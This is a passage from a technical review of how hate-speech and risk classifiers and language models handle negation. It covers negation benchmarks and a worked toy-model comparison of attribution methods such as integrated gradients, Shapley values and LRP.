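Functional tests show what a classifier does with clean, simple cases but give only indirect evidence about why, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge in the English study. A failure could come from gaps in the training data or from an architecture that cannot capture the pattern. Röttger and colleagues point out that their two BERT models share an architecture but differ on many tests, which shows that the data matters. But on negated hate, the two models differ by only one case out of 133. Both collections of tweets may have lacked negated hate, or the shared architecture may be unable to capture it, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Fine-tuning the models on some of the test cases might show which explanation is right, but scores on those cases would then no longer be evidence about unseen texts.

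Some of the items also require more than reversing a keyword. One example is "Let's not stand by while [group] are getting murdered", one of the English templates behind later versions of the test. The negation applies to standing by, and the sentence still says that the murders are happening. A classifier that identified the scope of negation perfectly would still have to work out that urging people to stop a murder is not hateful. Misclassifying this sentence is a real moderation error, but it is weaker evidence of negation blindness than misclassifying "No [group] deserves to die".

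The English test of negated hate has 133 cases but probably only about 19 different sentence templates, because Röttger and colleagues filled most templates with the names of seven groups, and 133 is seven times 19. That is enough to detect a system that almost always fails, but too few to rank two systems whose scores are ten points apart.

Passing one of these tests is less informative than failing it. Röttger and colleagues describe their tests as having negative predictive power, meaning that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness. In the sentiment tests, RoBERTa correctly classified 97.4% of sentences like "The food is not poor", but a developer who stopped there would have missed its 30.2% error rate when a few neutral words separated the negation cue from the praise.

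### Moderation models since then

The systems in the original HateCheck study are no longer current. Jigsaw has replaced the model behind Perspective, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, which reads text as raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary. The robustness tests they list cover mixed languages, disguised spellings, emoji and covert toxicity, among other things, but none covers negation. The 3.8% figure therefore doesn't apply to the newer model, and there is no obvious replacement for it.

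Developers can now also prompt a general language model to act as the moderator. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three fairly small open models this way on the English HateCheck cases. Llama-3-8B misjudged 36.95% of the negated hate and Flan-T5-XL 21.95%, so their accuracy was about 63% and 78%, a large improvement on 12%.

Llama-3 may have memorized some of the HateCheck test cases. It did best when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech, and Melis and colleagues suspect that the cases had leaked into its training data. They are confident that Flan-T5 had not seen the cases, so its 78% is more trustworthy, although it had received instruction training on other hate-speech and toxicity data.

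Their experiments also show that the wording of a prompt can shift the balance of errors. When they told Mistral, the third model, that offensive content is not always hate speech, its error rate on misleading harmless texts fell from 34.81% to 23.26%, but it missed more real hate. A developer who tested only negated hate might mistake such a shift for a better understanding of negation.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan et al., 2026) tested twelve language models in eight languages used in Southeast Asia and calls negation "a persistent frontier". On negated hate in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, two small Llama models were right in 43% of cases, Qwen in 56%, Google's Gemini in 73%, OpenAI's o3 in 86% and DeepSeek in 87%. (The bibliography lists o3-mini, so the OpenAI model tested may have been that smaller version.) The range was wider in Mandarin, from 32% for the larger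 Llama model to 96% for o3 and 99% for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's lead over o3 may not mean that it handles negation better. Its F1 score across all the Mandarin tests was 67.4, compared with 83.3 for o3. A model that rarely flags anything would show this pattern, for the same reason that SiftNinja did well on negated hate. The result for o3 is more convincing because o3 was also the strongest model overall.

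Fine-tuning the open models on hate speech from social media did not reliably help. In Thai and Vietnamese, it improved results less on negation than on threats and profanity, and in Indonesian, some models got worse at recognising hate expressed by negating a positive statement. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training data had plenty of overt hate but few examples in which polarity needed careful reading, so fine-tuning made the models more likely to rely on single words.

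The failure persists in small models, some of which still do worse than chance, but it has become much rarer in the strongest ones. Published scores on negated hate do not appear to cover the models released in late 2026, which may well have eliminated the remaining errors on sentences this simple.

A related weakness, the misclassification of counter-speech, has been more persistent. Counter-speech condemns a hateful statement by quoting it, as in "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and often contains no negation cue. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, Llama-3 got 93.75% of such quotations wrong, two and a half times its error rate on negated hate. The models in the Southeast Asian tests also did worst on counter-speech. Recognising "no" and "not" is evidently easier than recognising that a writer rejects the words being quoted. Reports about patients pose the same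 problem whenever they quote an allegation that someone else disputes.

### How often it matters in real posts

Functional tests cannot measure how often an error occurs in practice, because the tester decides how many negations to include. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) instead examined errors on existing collections of posts and machine-written statements. In 2024 they audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, and sorted a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by apparent cause. Negation accounted for 5% of the false alarms from Jigsaw's Perspective, 2% of those from Microsoft's service and none of those from the other three. It also accounted for 2% to 4% of the misses, while counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the false alarms.

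Hartmann and colleagues conclude that negation seems to cause these services fewer problems than other features of language do. Their counts do not establish that the services handle negation well, because a rare construction can cause few errors even if a classifier always gets it wrong. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 harmless posts negate a hateful statement, and a classifier flags all 5 along with 10% of the rest. Negation then causes 5 of about 105 false alarms, or about 5%, although the classifier ignores negation completely. The sorting also depended on SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, so errors in those estimates could have affected the counts.

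The same negation blindness would cause many more false alarms in text where denials are common. If 140 of the 1,000 harmless texts contained a negated keyword, roughly the proportion of negated terms in the Dutch medical records, that classifier would raise 140 false alarms because of negation and 86 for other reasons.

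## Benchmarks of negation for language models

A developer who prompts a general language model to classify reports relies on the model's existing ability to handle negation, because the model isn't trained further on labelled denials. Some benchmarks test this ability with negation in the text, as in a note that a patient "denies suicidal thoughts". Others put the negation in the question, as in "Which patient is not at risk?" A risk classifier mainly has to handle negation in the text, but the main benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 put it in the question.

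### Missing words

BERT learned to predict hidden words in pretraining, so early tests gave it sentences with a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2020) compared statements like "Birds can ___" with negated versions like "Birds cannot ___". A model that ignores the negation predicts "fly" for both. According to *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022), Kassner and Schütze concluded that transformer models do not learn the meaning of negation. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) drew its tests from experiments on human readers and found that BERT "fails completely to show generalizable understanding of negation".

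Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) replied that such models do respond to negation when the context gives a reason for it. The objection is partly convincing, because "Birds cannot ___" has countless true completions and nothing in the sentence favours one of them. People usually deny something that a reader might otherwise expect, as when a doctor writes "no fracture" after a patient's fall. Failure on sentences without context is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles negation in medical reports.

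### Inferences and passages

Inference tests can make the right answer depend on negation. "He owns a poodle" entails "He owns a dog", but negation reverses the entailment, so "He does not own a dog" entails "He does not own a poodle". Tan and Blanco fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, a caption-based inference corpus, and tested them on NMoNLI, a set of negated examples like this one. Each model got only 6% right, far below chance, so the models had probably learned how words like "dog" and "poodle" relate but ignored "not".

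ScoNe mixes such reversals with negations that leave the answer unchanged. The same two models scored 63% and 64% on it, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early model working from a prompt alone, scored 64%. A model can average in the sixties while failing nearly all the reversals. After fine-tuning on the two benchmarks' own training examples, BERT and RoBERTa exceeded 99% on several test subsets. They may have learned patterns specific to these sentences rather than a general rule, but their architecture does not prevent them from reversing their answers when negation requires it.

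CondaQA, which Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović published in 2022, tests a skill closer to reading a report. It pairs each question with several versions of a passage: the original with its negation, a paraphrase, a version in which the negation has a different scope, and an affirmative version. In an invented example, the original is "The ward had no free beds" and the question is whether the ward could take another patient. The answer is no for the original and for the paraphrase "Every bed on the ward was full", but yes for the affirmative version, "The ward had free beds".

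Besides accuracy, CondaQA measures group consistency, the percentage of groups in which a model answers every version correctly. The table gives results from Tan and Blanco, who took some of them from the original study. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on CondaQA, and the other two models were prompted.

| Model | Accuracy | Original and paraphrase both right | Original and changed scope both right | All versions right |
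|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.3 | 44.2 | 14.8 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 13.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 14.8 |

If BERT's errors were independent, it would answer both members of a pair correctly about 21% of the time (0.463 × 0.463). It did so for 44.2% of the paraphrase pairs and 14.8% of the pairs with changed scope. Accuracy alone does not show this pattern. A model that tends to repeat its answer regardless of changes to the negation would produce it, since repeating an answer helps when the meaning stays the same and hurts when it changes.

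### Negated questions a model should be able to answer

A model can also get a negated question wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by asking each question with and without negation. They gave models a passage about Jimi Hendrix and asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, and then who did not. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both times, and the second answer counts as negation blindness only because the first was correct.

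Their questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with web documents, and were posed in yes/no, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer formats. Their blindness score divides repeated answers by all questions, including those a model got wrong in the positive form, so a model that knows less has fewer chances to appear blind. A corrected rate removes this advantage by dividing by only the positive questions answered correctly. The table gives their score in per cent, followed in brackets by the corrected rate, calculated from their figures.

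| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Filling a gap | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.9 (40.7) | 36.0 (38.0) | 49.2 (57.0) | 43.0 (48.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 (45.5) | 67.7 (71.1) | 49.2 (56.6) | 34.3 (39.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 (34.9) | 67.1 (70.1) | 42.7 (50.7) | 27.8 (32.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 (55.1) | 34.0 (35.1) | 53.4 (59.6) | 26.1 (30.8) |

The correction changes one of Kim and colleagues' conclusions. They report that GPT-3.5 was the least blind model on yes/no questions although Mistral was more accurate, and they take this as evidence that a more accurate model is not always less blind. But GPT-3.5 answered only 75.8% of the positive yes/no questions correctly, against Mistral's 91.0%, and among the questions each model could answer, Mistral repeated its answer less often. The free answers still support their general point, because Claude was slightly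 less accurate than Mistral on both forms and still repeated its answers slightly less often, with or without the correction.

Benchmark results depend as much on the question format as on the model. Llama and Mistral repeated about 70% of their correct answers in multiple choice but fewer than 40% in free answers, so a single blindness rate for either model would mean little. Some yes/no items use an odd notation, such as "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", and a model may fail on them because it misinterprets the braces.

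Larger models did better, with lower scores being better. In multiple choice, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 37 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. Reasoning before answering also helped. In free answers, OpenAI's o1 scored 35.1, compared with 43.0 for GPT-3.5, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason at length scored 17.4, compared with 46.9 for the ordinary version.

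More recent models still make this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", as in "What is not the capital of India?", and counted how often a model repeated an answer it had got right before the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The open model Gemma 3 27B had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 37.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 71.1%.

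When the two commercial models changed their answer, the new answer was of the right kind (such as a city replacing a city) about 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their answer least often on one set of questions about photographs (39% and 26%, respectively) and most often on SynthWorlds, which requires several steps of reasoning about invented people (68% and 65%).

Greater knowledge made the error more likely. Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern with well-known answers, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. For Llama 3.1, the blindness score differed by 31 points between the least and most popular quarters of answers. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a model that can name the capital of Spain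 has the information it needs to avoid that answer.

These rates probably overstate how often negation causes trouble in ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model might treat the negation as a mistake and give the fact the user seems to want. Kim and colleagues reject this explanation, citing the written reasoning of their Qwen model. In one case, the model first identified the footballer who was sent off in a match and then recognized that the question was about a player who was not. This shows that a model can detect the negation if it reasons for long enough, but it doesn't explain why a model without that reasoning missed it.

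The scoring has two smaller problems. Yoon and colleagues count any different answer of the right kind as a success, so if a person had two occupations, a model could pass by naming the second in reply to a negated question. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own, although human annotators agreed with its judgement of repetition for 100 of the 102 Gemma answers they compared. Neither problem could account for repetition rates of 40% to 50%.

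Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, and published results on these negated questions do not appear to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Because reasoning helped the older models so much, a current model's results may depend heavily on whether it reasons before answering.

### Other ways to negate

*Thunder-NUBench*, by Lee and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell the true negation of a sentence from sentences that merely resemble it, because inserting "not" into a question tests only a narrow skill. For example, the negation of "All the patients recovered" is "Not all the patients recovered", while "No patients recovered" makes a stronger claim. Models often fail to make such distinctions, according to a summary in Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026). In a report, "not all the wounds were superficial" and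 "none of the wounds were superficial" may call for different responses.

The form of a negation cue can affect accuracy even when the meaning is the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy depending on whether the negation was expressed by a prefix or the word "not". On CondaQA, Tan and Blanco's Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 56.4% of the questions with affixes such as "un-", 60.5% of those with single-word cues and 67.5% of those with phrases such as "no longer". Each type of cue appeared in different questions, so the cue may not be the whole cause of these differences.

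*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025) tested inference in several languages and found higher accuracy in English, which has fairly fixed word order, than in Czech or German. It also found that larger models may handle negation better, in line with the results for Llama. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the older models in *Language models are not naysayers* gained little from size without instruction tuning.

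### Moral dilemmas and the 77% figure

Elkins and Chun tested negation in recommendations about what someone should do. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, two from each of seven fields. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two other wordings tied the act to a goal, such as saving the daughter even if it means robbing the store. Each model judged each wording 30 times, giving 26,880 responses.

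The audit counts disagreement with a "should not" statement as endorsement of the act. By this count, four small open models endorsed the act in 24% of responses to "should" statements and 77% of responses to "should not" statements. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* repeats the 77% figure as the rate at which open models endorse prohibited actions.

The small models mostly disagreed with both statements. They agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time (77% disagreement). They may have ignored "not", as Elkins and Chun suggest, or they may have tended to disagree with any statement. Testing a statement about a different act, such as "He should ask the hospital for help", would help to separate the two explanations.

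One of the military dilemmas suggests that the small models did not always ignore "not". A soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, and the models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both wordings. Elkins and Chun interpret this as ignoring the negation. By their own definition, however, this means the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not, as a consistent model would.

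Human coding weakens the 77% figure further. Two annotators read 198 responses from the 16 models, including the reasons the models gave. Of the 102 responses that the audit had automatically counted as endorsements, 39 were not genuine, and in 25 of those the model gave reasons against the act. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support for the act fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not". The format may have caused some of the contradictions, because the models had to state a decision before giving their reasons.

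To compare fields, Elkins and Chun use an index that subtracts the lowest endorsement rate across the four wordings from the highest, so 0 means a stable position. The index averaged 0.65 for financial dilemmas, 0.63 for military and business ones, 0.45 for law, 0.38 for science, 0.37 for education and 0.36 for medicine. With two dilemmas per field, these differences could easily come from the particular stories, and Elkins and Chun call them exploratory. Across models, the index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small open models. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.71, was less stable than one of the small open models.

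The index is a poor measure of negation blindness. It includes the two longer wordings, which change more than the polarity, and it can miss the problem. For example, a model that ignores "not" and agrees with half of all statements would agree with "should" 50% of the time and disagree with "should not" 50% of the time. The difference between these two wordings would be 0, so the model would look stable. Elkins and Chun also point out that the audit did not test whether models obey prohibitions in their instructions.

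### Why the measures disagree

Most of these benchmarks measure either accuracy on the negated items, consistency across a pair, or the shift in score that the negation causes. These measures can give very different results, as in this invented example. Three models score "the patient has suicidal thoughts", "the patient denies suicidal thoughts" and a note that does not mention suicidal thoughts. A score above 0 means high risk, and the developer wants the denial labelled low risk.

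| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when affirmed | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| Score when negated | 1.0 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Score without the keyword | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
| Negated note labelled correctly | no | yes | yes |
| Both notes labelled correctly | no | no | yes |
| Shift caused by the negation | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of effect retained | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Model A mislabels the denial although the negation removes most of the keyword's effect, so a different threshold would fix its labels. Model B labels the denial correctly because it labels both notes low risk, so it would miss the patient who admits to suicidal thoughts. Model C labels both notes correctly because its two scores happen to fall on either side of 0, but the denial retains 90% of the keyword's effect, and a little additional alarming language elsewhere in the note would push its score over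 the threshold.

Real language models can resemble model A. *How Language Models Process Negation* compared the scores models gave to a correct and an incorrect next word on matched positive and negated prompts. Most models were nearly perfect on positive prompts and much worse on negated ones, yet the negation consistently shifted their scores.

A shift in score does not prove that a model understands negation, because a model that reacts to "not" anywhere in a text will also show one. The size of the shift also depends on the scale of the model's scores, so a shift of 5.0 in one model may mean less than a shift of 2.0 in another. Using the share of effect retained corrects for scale, but control texts are still necessary.

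Developers often cannot see the scores of commercial models that return only text. They can still measure consistency across pairs and run each prompt many times to estimate how often the label changes. The most informative pairs would be those in which the other evidence of risk falls just below the threshold, since a model like C would fail on them.

### What applies to fine-tuned classifiers

The results for BERT and RoBERTa on inference and CondaQA apply most directly to text classifiers, because those models had been fine-tuned and the negation was in the text. The inference results again point to training data, rather than architecture, as the main cause of failure. The gap-filling results transfer poorly because they measure which word a pretrained model predicts, whereas fine-tuning adds a head that may use the same internal information differently.

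The rates for negated questions cannot be used to estimate how often a classifier will misread negated text. A fine-tuned risk classifier receives no question and never has to give an alternative to a ruled-out answer. Even with a prompted classifier, a developer can avoid most of the problem by asking "Is this patient at risk?" instead of "Is this patient not at risk?" The model then only has to interpret the denial in the note. GPT-5.6 Luna's 52% repetition rate therefore does not mean that it would misread half of all denials. The closest evidence on how well a strong model reads negated text is o3's high accuracy on negated hate.

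Prompting a small, newer model can work less well than fine-tuning an older one. On NevIR, where a model has to match queries to documents that differ in negation, Tan and Blanco's fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored 69.7% and 73.8%. Prompted Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 43.1% and 47.8%.

If strongly held answers are harder to negate, as one finding about negated questions suggests, strong keywords in classifiers may be too. "Suicidal" might then retain a larger share of its effect after "denies" than a weaker keyword such as "tearful". A developer could check this by measuring the share retained for keywords of different strengths, using the same negation cue and sentence structure.

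## What word-level attribution gives a negated keyword

The tests so far compare a classifier's outputs on different texts. An attribution method instead takes a single prediction and gives each word a number for how much it contributed to the score. Software usually shows these numbers as a heatmap, with one colour for words that raised the score and another for words that lowered it. If "suicidal" is the brightest word in "the patient denies suicidal thoughts", a developer may conclude that the model ignored "denies".

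That conclusion does not follow, because when two words affect the score jointly, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them, and the common methods divide it differently. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much the choice of method matters.

### A model with one keyword and one cue

Let k be 1 if a text contains the keyword and 0 if it does not, and let n do the same for the negation cue. The model computes

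score = 4k + ckn

A text that affirms the keyword scores 4, and a text without it scores 0. The cue has no effect on its own, but it changes the score by c when the keyword is present, so a negated text scores 4 + c. The term ckn is an interaction, the part of a prediction that depends on both words together.

The share of the effect retained is therefore (4 + c)/4, which is 1 for c = 0, 0.75 for c = −1, 0 for c = −4 and −1 for c = −8.

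### Occlusion and gradient × input

Occlusion removes one word and measures how far the score falls. Removing the keyword from the negated text takes the score from 4 + c to 0, so the keyword gets 4 + c. Removing the cue takes the score from 4 + c to 4, so the cue gets c. With c = −4, the negated text scores 0, the same as a blank text, but the keyword gets 0 and the cue gets −4. These attributions add up to −4 instead of 0 because occlusion counts the interaction once for each word.

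Gradient × input leaves every word in place and multiplies each input's value by the slope of the score, meaning how steeply the score changes when that input changes very slightly. A real word enters the network as a vector, so the method does this for every number in the vector and adds up the results. In the toy model, the slope for k is 4 + cn, which is 4 + c when the cue is present, so the keyword gets the same value as under occlusion. The cue's value also matches its value under occlusion.

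The two methods agree here because the score is linear in k when n is fixed, and linear in n when k is fixed. Real networks are nonlinear, so the methods can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, so gradient × input assigns the input 0, although the input changed the output from 0 to 1. The same problem occurs when a developer explains the probability instead of the score. At a score of 8.0 the sigmoid function has a slope of about 0.0003, so a word that the classifier relies on heavily can get almost no attribution.

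### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat regions by averaging the slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline, a reference input that should contain no signal, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. For input i, the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy model, the baseline is a text with neither word, so k and n both equal α along the path from baseline to input. The slope for the keyword is 4 + cα, which averages 4 + c/2, and the slope for the cue is cα, which averages c/2.

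These two attributions sum to 4 + c, the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds in general for integrated gradients. Developers can also use it to check their software, which approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value.

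The result depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every word's vector to zero, which matches no real text but worked well for them. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also tests a variant called Sequential IG, which replaces one word at a time with a mask token and holds the others fixed. In the toy model, n then stays at 1 while k rises from 0 to 1, so the keyword gets 4 + c, as under occlusion. If negation fully cancels the keyword, the standard method gives the keyword 2 and the variant gives it 0, and a heatmap labelled "integrated gradients" could show either value.

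One might instead use the affirmed text as the baseline for its negated partner. If the two differ in a single token, such as "has" and "denies", every other word is the same in both texts and gets an attribution of 0. "Denies" then gets the entire difference between the two scores, which the developer could have found by subtraction.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their method, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The idea is to add the words to an empty text one at a time, record how much each changes the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, word i gets

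φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, and f(S) is the score with only the words in S present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before i.

In the toy model, the keyword and the cue can be added in only two orders. If the keyword is added first, it gets 4 and the cue gets c. If the cue is added first, it gets 0 and the keyword gets 4 + c. The averages are 4 + c/2 for the keyword and c/2 for the cue, the same as for integrated gradients.

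| c | Score of negated text | Share retained | Keyword, integrated gradients and Shapley | Cue, integrated gradients and Shapley | Keyword, occlusion | Cue, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values credit half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

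Shapley values also take far more computation. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words, and the number doubles with each additional word, so SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Many of the subsets are unlike any text in the model's training data.

Attributions also depend on what it means for a word to be absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that published methods define this differently. Some retrain the model without the feature, some average over the values it takes in other data, and some substitute a fixed baseline. If SHAP averages over a set of notes of which 10% contain the keyword and, independently, 50% contain a cue, the toy model with c = −4 has an average score of 0.2. For the same model and negated text, this change in the comparison alone gives the keyword 0.9 instead of 2 and the cue −1.1 instead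 of −2.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves for fourteen methods in general what the toy model shows for one interaction. Each method splits the output into effects of single inputs and effects of groups, then assigns portions of both to the inputs. In the paper's example, a scene classifier adds 3 if an image contains a book and another 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp together. With all three present, the book gets 3⅔ as a Shapley value and 5 under occlusion. Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute each interaction's effect exactly once among the inputs involved. Shapley values and integrated gradients do this, but occlusion gives the full 2 to each of the three objects.

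A method can measure negation blindness without dividing credit fairly. In the toy model, occlusion fails the fairness test, but its value for the keyword divided by 4 is exactly the share of the effect retained under negation. This holds only because the toy cue has no effect alone and removing a word doesn't otherwise disrupt the toy model. Removing "suicidal" from a real note leaves "the patient denies thoughts", which may change a network's output in unexpected ways.

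### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the classifier's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. Where a layer adds up its inputs, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. The total stays the same at every step, except for any share assigned to the network's bias terms.

LRP needs a separate rule for products, because neither factor contributes anything without the other. In the toy model with c = −8, the negated text scores 4 − 8 = −4. LRP assigns 4 to the first term, which belongs to the keyword, and −8 to the product of keyword and cue. One rule splits the −8 equally, which gives the keyword 0 and the cue −4, as with integrated gradients. Another rule assigns all of the −8 to one factor. If that factor is the keyword, the keyword gets −4 in total and the cue gets 0. If it is the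 cue, the keyword gets 4 and the cue gets −8. The keyword's score in the same text can therefore be −4, 0 or 4, depending on the rule.

Even with the rule fixed, the attributions depend on the order of calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Similarly, writing the toy model as k(4 + cn) leaves every score unchanged, but with c = −8 equal splitting gives the keyword −2 instead of 0.

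Attention in transformers multiplies weights by vectors, so how an attribution method divides credit between the two affects what it shows about negation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit passes through the vectors. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits it equally between weights and vectors. If "denies" works only by reducing the attention weight on "suicidal", the first rule gives "denies" no credit for this, and the heatmap shows "suicidal" more faintly while "denies" appears to have no effect.

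Tests on real transformers have found large differences between attribution methods. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a task where the correct attribution is known. When a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, the verb's subject should get a high attribution. They counted how often the two highest-scoring tokens included part of the subject. For the small version of GPT-2, gradient × input succeeded in 26% of cases, slightly below the 28% for random scores, while LRP with constant attention weights reached 74% and AttnLRP 71%. On a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP reached 88% and LRP with constant attention weights 69%.

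You et al. compared several methods with occlusion on BERT models that classify film reviews. On short sentences from SST, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for LRP with constant weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00, respectively. You et al. treat occlusion as the standard but acknowledge that masking a token can produce an unnatural input, so the low correlations do not establish which method is at fault. Either way, a developer who switches methods may get an unrelated heatmap.

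### Reading a keyword's attribution

In the table, the model with c = −4 handles the negation perfectly, but integrated gradients and Shapley values still give its keyword an attribution of 2, half of what the keyword gets when affirmed. The attribution stays positive until c reaches −8, where the negation fully reverses the keyword's effect. A red "suicidal" in a denial is therefore to be expected from these methods even if the classifier works well.

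The keyword also dominates the heatmap for some classifiers that get the label wrong, even though the negation removed most of its effect. Model A in the earlier comparison (6.0 affirmed, 1.0 negated, −1.0 without the keyword) is an example. If "denies" has no effect alone, integrated gradients assign 4.5 to "suicidal" and −2.5 to "denies".

A strong attribution on the cue is no more conclusive. The additive classifier 4k − 4n deducts 4 points wherever a cue appears, and every method gives its cue −4. Integrated gradients also give the cue −4 in the model with c = −8, which reverses the keyword.

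The keyword's attribution distinguishes the two models. In the additive model, it is 4 in both texts of a minimal pair, while in the model with an interaction, it falls from 4 in the affirmed text to 0 in the negated one. For integrated gradients and Shapley values in the toy model, this fall is always half the size of the interaction, regardless of the cue's effect on its own. The useful comparison is therefore between the keyword's attributions in the two texts, together with the model's scores for both texts and for a text without the keyword. In a real network, other words' attributions may change too, and control texts are often a simpler way to test for an interaction. Methods that attribute effects to pairs of words aim to measure the interaction directly.

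Researchers still tend to read heatmaps one text at a time. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that integrated gradients consistently highlighted adjectives, negations and intensifiers in sentiment texts, in line with human intuition. An additive model would produce the same highlights. *An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection* (2026) found that attribution in false alarms was concentrated on isolated words, and interprets this as over-reliance on a single trigger. This interpretation is somewhat plausible for false alarms, where the score is known to be too high, but model A shows that a keyword can also dominate the attribution when the model handles the negation mostly correctly.

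*Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) gives a likely example of a cue that acts alone. When language models judged the sentiment of words with negative affixes, integrated gradients gave the affixes high attributions, which the study links to their ability to flip a word's sentiment. But the models also labelled such words negative too often, so they may simply have treated the affix as a sign of negative sentiment. The attributions showed no clear pattern when the task was to say whether a word contained a negation, although the affix should matter most there.

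To compare attribution methods, *SyntaxShap* (2024) used 267 pairs of sentences with and without negation. It converted each method's attributions to ranks, then checked whether they were more alike when Mistral 7B predicted the same next word for both sentences, as it did for 90 pairs. Ranks would discard too much information to measure negation blindness. In the toy model, the keyword's attribution under integrated gradients is always 4 higher than the cue's, so the keyword ranks first whether the model ignores the negation, cancels the keyword or reverses it.

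### "Not good" and "never fails"

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed application of these methods to negated sentiment words. It studies the older LSTM networks and first tests the methods on arithmetic, where the correct attributions are known.

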